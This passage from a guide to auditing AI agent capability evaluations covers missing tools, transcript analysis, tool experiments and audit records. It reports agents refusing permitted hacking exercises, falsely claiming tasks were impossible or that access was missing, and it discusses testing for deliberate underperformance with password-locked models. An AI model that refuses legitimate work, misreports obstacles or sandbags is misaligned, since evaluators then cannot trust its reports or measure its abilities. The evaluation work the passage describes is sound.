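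To fix a failure in the final test, an evaluator can repair the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success. METR also wants a written explanation for every failed run, so that an outsider can read the transcripts and check how the evaluator classified them.

METR divides failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs, and a missing tool can cause any of them. It lists poor tooling among the causes of spurious failures. In its view, though, a failure may be real if the right tool would take a lot of work to build or identify, and it calls a failure a trade-off if a simple tool would help on one task but nobody could make one for every task. These distinctions suit METR's guidelines, which are mainly about general abilities, but an attacker has only one task and doesn't care whether a tool is useless for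 others. To support an inability claim, the evaluator should therefore correct any failure that a reachable tool would fix, whichever category it belongs to. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expects.

In October 2025, AISI published an analysis of 6,390 transcripts that showed how much a success rate can conceal. Nine models had each made ten attempts at 71 hacking exercises, using a command line, Python, two programs for examining compiled software and a tool for submitting answers. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by entering an apology in the submission tool. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three others called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although agents in this harness were supposed to call one in nearly every message.

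Most of these problems involve refusals or prompting. AISI did not count missing tools, and it couldn't tell whether the models would have solved more exercises without the problems. But if it had looked only at the success rate, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model that refused.

The study also shows that an agent's complaints are unreliable evidence of a gap. One model ended an attempt with a long farewell in which it blamed its lack of access to the program files. On ten unsolved exercises, three of the older models spent 20–60% of their messages saying that the task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. The newest models hardly ever did this. An auditor who reads such a complaint should check whether the supposedly missing item was available to the agent.

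Error messages are more reliable. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest searching for timeouts, denied permissions, output that breaks off early, and messages that a command or software module doesn't exist. They also recommend reading runs that came close to a limit, and cases where an agent failed an easy task after solving harder ones.

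Results from several models can show which tasks to check first. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a search of a customer-service benchmark for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse. The search uncovered faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Agents reliably solved 40.0% of the sound tasks on average, compared with 20.8% of all 50, so they must have reliably solved fewer than 2% of the faulty ones. The faults were errors and ambiguities in the tasks themselves, but a missing tool can also make every agent fail.

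An auditor with thousands of transcripts needs an automated search. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using a list of keywords and found that models often refused in other words. They advise checking any automated search against human judgements, including a sample of transcripts that the search did not flag. Searching with an AI model is affordable. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, so checking all 6,390 at that rate would cost about £2,100.

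Suppose the auditor of the register evaluation fixes the errors they find, then reads 60 new runs and sees no failure caused by a missing or broken tool. If such failures affected a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent runs would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that such failures affect no more than about 5% of runs.

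That bound covers only failures that the auditor can recognise. If the auditor would notice 60% of the failures, the bound rises to about 8%. There is no bound on failures that appear to be caused by a weak model. All 60 register runs lacked a handwriting reader, but none produced an error message that would have revealed the missing tool.

### Trying out more tools

An experiment can reveal a gap that nobody would notice by reading a transcript. The auditor gathers candidate tools for every function marked "replaceable" or "absent", for the seven functions the experts added, and for anything the human testers chose. The agent then attempts development tasks, separate from the final ones, with and without each candidate.

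The handwriting reader raises the success rate from 4% to 33%, so its function was wrongly marked "replaceable". But some tools help only in combination. Suppose the auditor also tries the bishop's copies of the registers and a program that compares two transcriptions and picks the more likely reading of each word.

| Tools added | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Handwriting reader | 33% |
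| Reader and bishop's copies | 33% |
| Reader and comparison program | 33% |
| All three | 39% |

The copies help only if the agent can reconcile them with the originals, and the comparison program needs at least two transcriptions. Together they raise the success rate of the reading step from 80% to 95%, which adds 6 percentage points overall. This gain is larger than the tolerance, but an auditor who added the tools one at a time would have missed it.

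Auditors can't test every combination of tools, so a practical compromise is to add all the candidates for one step together and test them separately only if the group improves the agent's performance. This can miss a useful tool when a harmful one in the same group cancels out its benefit, so if a promising group makes no difference, the auditor should also try it with some of its tools removed.

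The auditor also needs to write down a stopping rule before the experiments start. Otherwise an evaluator who hopes for a low score can stop as soon as a few tools add little to it. The rule for the registers is to stop when two groups in a row each add less than 5 points.

Showing that a gain is that small takes many runs. If the agent succeeds in 33% of runs both with and without a group of tools, with 50 runs of each kind, the true gain could still be about 15 points. To rule out a gain of more than 5 points with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 480 runs of each kind, even if the two success rates were equal. At $2 a run, each new group of tools costs $960 to test, because the auditor can reuse the runs without it. An evaluator who can afford only 50 runs of each kind should say that the experiment could have missed a gain of 15 points.

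AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. It can save runs, but the auditor still has to decide how many tools to try. METR's guidelines let evaluators stop after they have dealt with the five main causes of failure, even if new kinds of failure are appearing. This keeps the work manageable, but some of the remaining failures might also be easy to fix.

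The experiments can only test tools on the candidate list, so they can't show the value of a program that neither the experts nor the human testers thought of.

### Testing the audit

To test whether the audit works, a colleague who takes no part in it makes several copies of the evaluation and removes one necessary tool from some of them. The auditors know that a copy may be incomplete, but not which ones are. The colleague leaves some copies intact because otherwise a team that reported a gap every time would appear to have a perfect record.

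A few successes are only weak evidence that the auditors would notice most missing tools. If they notice all five tools that the colleague removed, they can be 95% confident only that they would notice at least 55% of such omissions. Noticing ten out of ten would raise this to 74%. Each trial takes up much of an audit, so a small evaluator might test only how well its auditors read transcripts, by adding some from runs that lacked a needed tool. The share of these added transcripts that the auditors recognise can then replace the guess of 60% in the calculation above.

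The colleague should also break some tools instead of removing them, for instance by deleting a handwriting program's trained model. An auditor who only compares lists of installed software would find nothing wrong with that copy.

Evaluators have used hidden answers to test other procedures. METR suggests trying out an evaluation on a "password-locked" model, which shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a certain password. AISI used an auditing game, in which one side hides something and the other has to find it, to evaluate ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance.

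A colleague can remove only the tools that someone has already thought to include. The auditors could therefore notice every planted omission and still miss a tool that nobody in the organisation has heard of, but that an outside team may know about.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve the score significantly. Ideally, another team would then try to improve it. AISI took a step in this direction in November 2024, when it offered a bounty for new agent harnesses to help assess dangerous capabilities.

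In such a challenge, the outside team should have the same model, budget and attacker profile as the evaluator. It can work on the development tasks, but the evaluator should run the team's entry on the final ones. Both sides must be scored on the same tasks. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes a team that adapted the public InterCode harness, fixed minor technical problems and excluded some exercises as unsolvable. These were sensible repairs, but removing unsolved tasks raises a score without improving the agent. For example, an agent that solves 60 of 100 exercises scores 60%, but dropping ten that it failed raises its score to 67%.

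In the register audit, the outside team finds a public list of local surnames. With it, the agent matches names correctly 95% of the time instead of 80%, and its overall success rate rises from 39% to 46%. Neither expert team had listed this function, though the overlap between their lists had suggested that about two functions were missing. The auditor's rule had already ended the search for tools, so without the outside team's challenge, the measured success rate would have been 7 points too low.

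If the outsiders don't beat the score, this shows only that one team failed with the time and effort it had. A week of work by that team doesn't show what an attacker could do in thirty days. When the evaluation concerns a real threat, the evaluator also has to vet the outsiders and keep their work confidential, because an entry that beats the score is a better way to attack.

### The audit record

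After the challenge, the evaluator runs the final tasks again with the improved tool set and writes a record of the audit. The record for the registers might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot build the table for the reference attacker |
| Setup | Exact versions of the model, harness, tool set and tasks |
| Attacker profile | Up to five people with $18,000 and thirty days, who rent computing and use public software |
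| Functions | 29 needed: 24 present, 3 replaceable and tested, 2 absent |
| Known gaps | No person to consult, and no commercial transcription service, because it runs outside the sandbox |
| Checks | Two expert lists, human testers, 60 transcripts, tool experiments, five planted omissions (all noticed), one outside challenge |
| Result | 44% in 200 runs, compared with 4% with the original tools |
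| Likely direction of error | Too low, because the attacker could fill both gaps |
| Decision | Withdraw the claim |
| Date | 7 October 2026, with a new audit due by 7 January 2027 |

The versions matter because a later tester needs to know which setup produced the result. The International Network recommends numbering them consistently, so that anyone can tell a change in an evaluation's design from a small fix. It also warns that a company may run a weakened version of a model without announcing it. The record should therefore state who ran the model and whether its results on familiar tests matched the published ones.

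Readers can better use a score if they know whether errors made it too high or too low. If an evaluation both lacks tools and gives hints that an attacker wouldn't have, the record should list the two problems separately, because they may not cancel out. A list of tools that made no difference is also useful to other evaluators. AISI's researchers share negative results with one another to avoid repeating work.

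A record describes the tools that existed on its date. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two kinds of change that could justify new tests. One is a major change to the system, such as access to new tools, a longer context window, or a fine-tuning service for customers. The other is progress elsewhere, such as a new agent framework or a new way to bypass safeguards. Most of these changes require repeating only part of the audit.

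| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | The marks for replaceable functions, the transcripts and the tool experiments |
| A new harness or a tighter sandbox | The small job for each function, and a sample of transcripts |
| A new public tool or agent framework | The experiments for the functions it serves |
| A large fall in prices | The list of reachable tools, then experiments with any additions |
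| A report of a real attacker using an unlisted function | The function table and the experiments for that step |

Checking takes the most work with a new model because the model may fail in new ways. In AISI's transcripts, one model kept repeating itself, while another switched back and forth between approaches. A new model may also be able to read eighteenth-century handwriting without a tool, or make good use of a program that its predecessor ignored.

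AISI begins with automated tests that take a few days, and moves on to more intensive work if the results are surprising. To save effort, an auditor could likewise try a new handwriting program on a few development tasks first, and start the full experiment only if the success rate changes. Useful programs can also appear without anyone on the project hearing of them, so the record needs an expiry date even if none of the listed events occurs. On that date, the evaluator should ask for new lists from experts who did not write the old ones.
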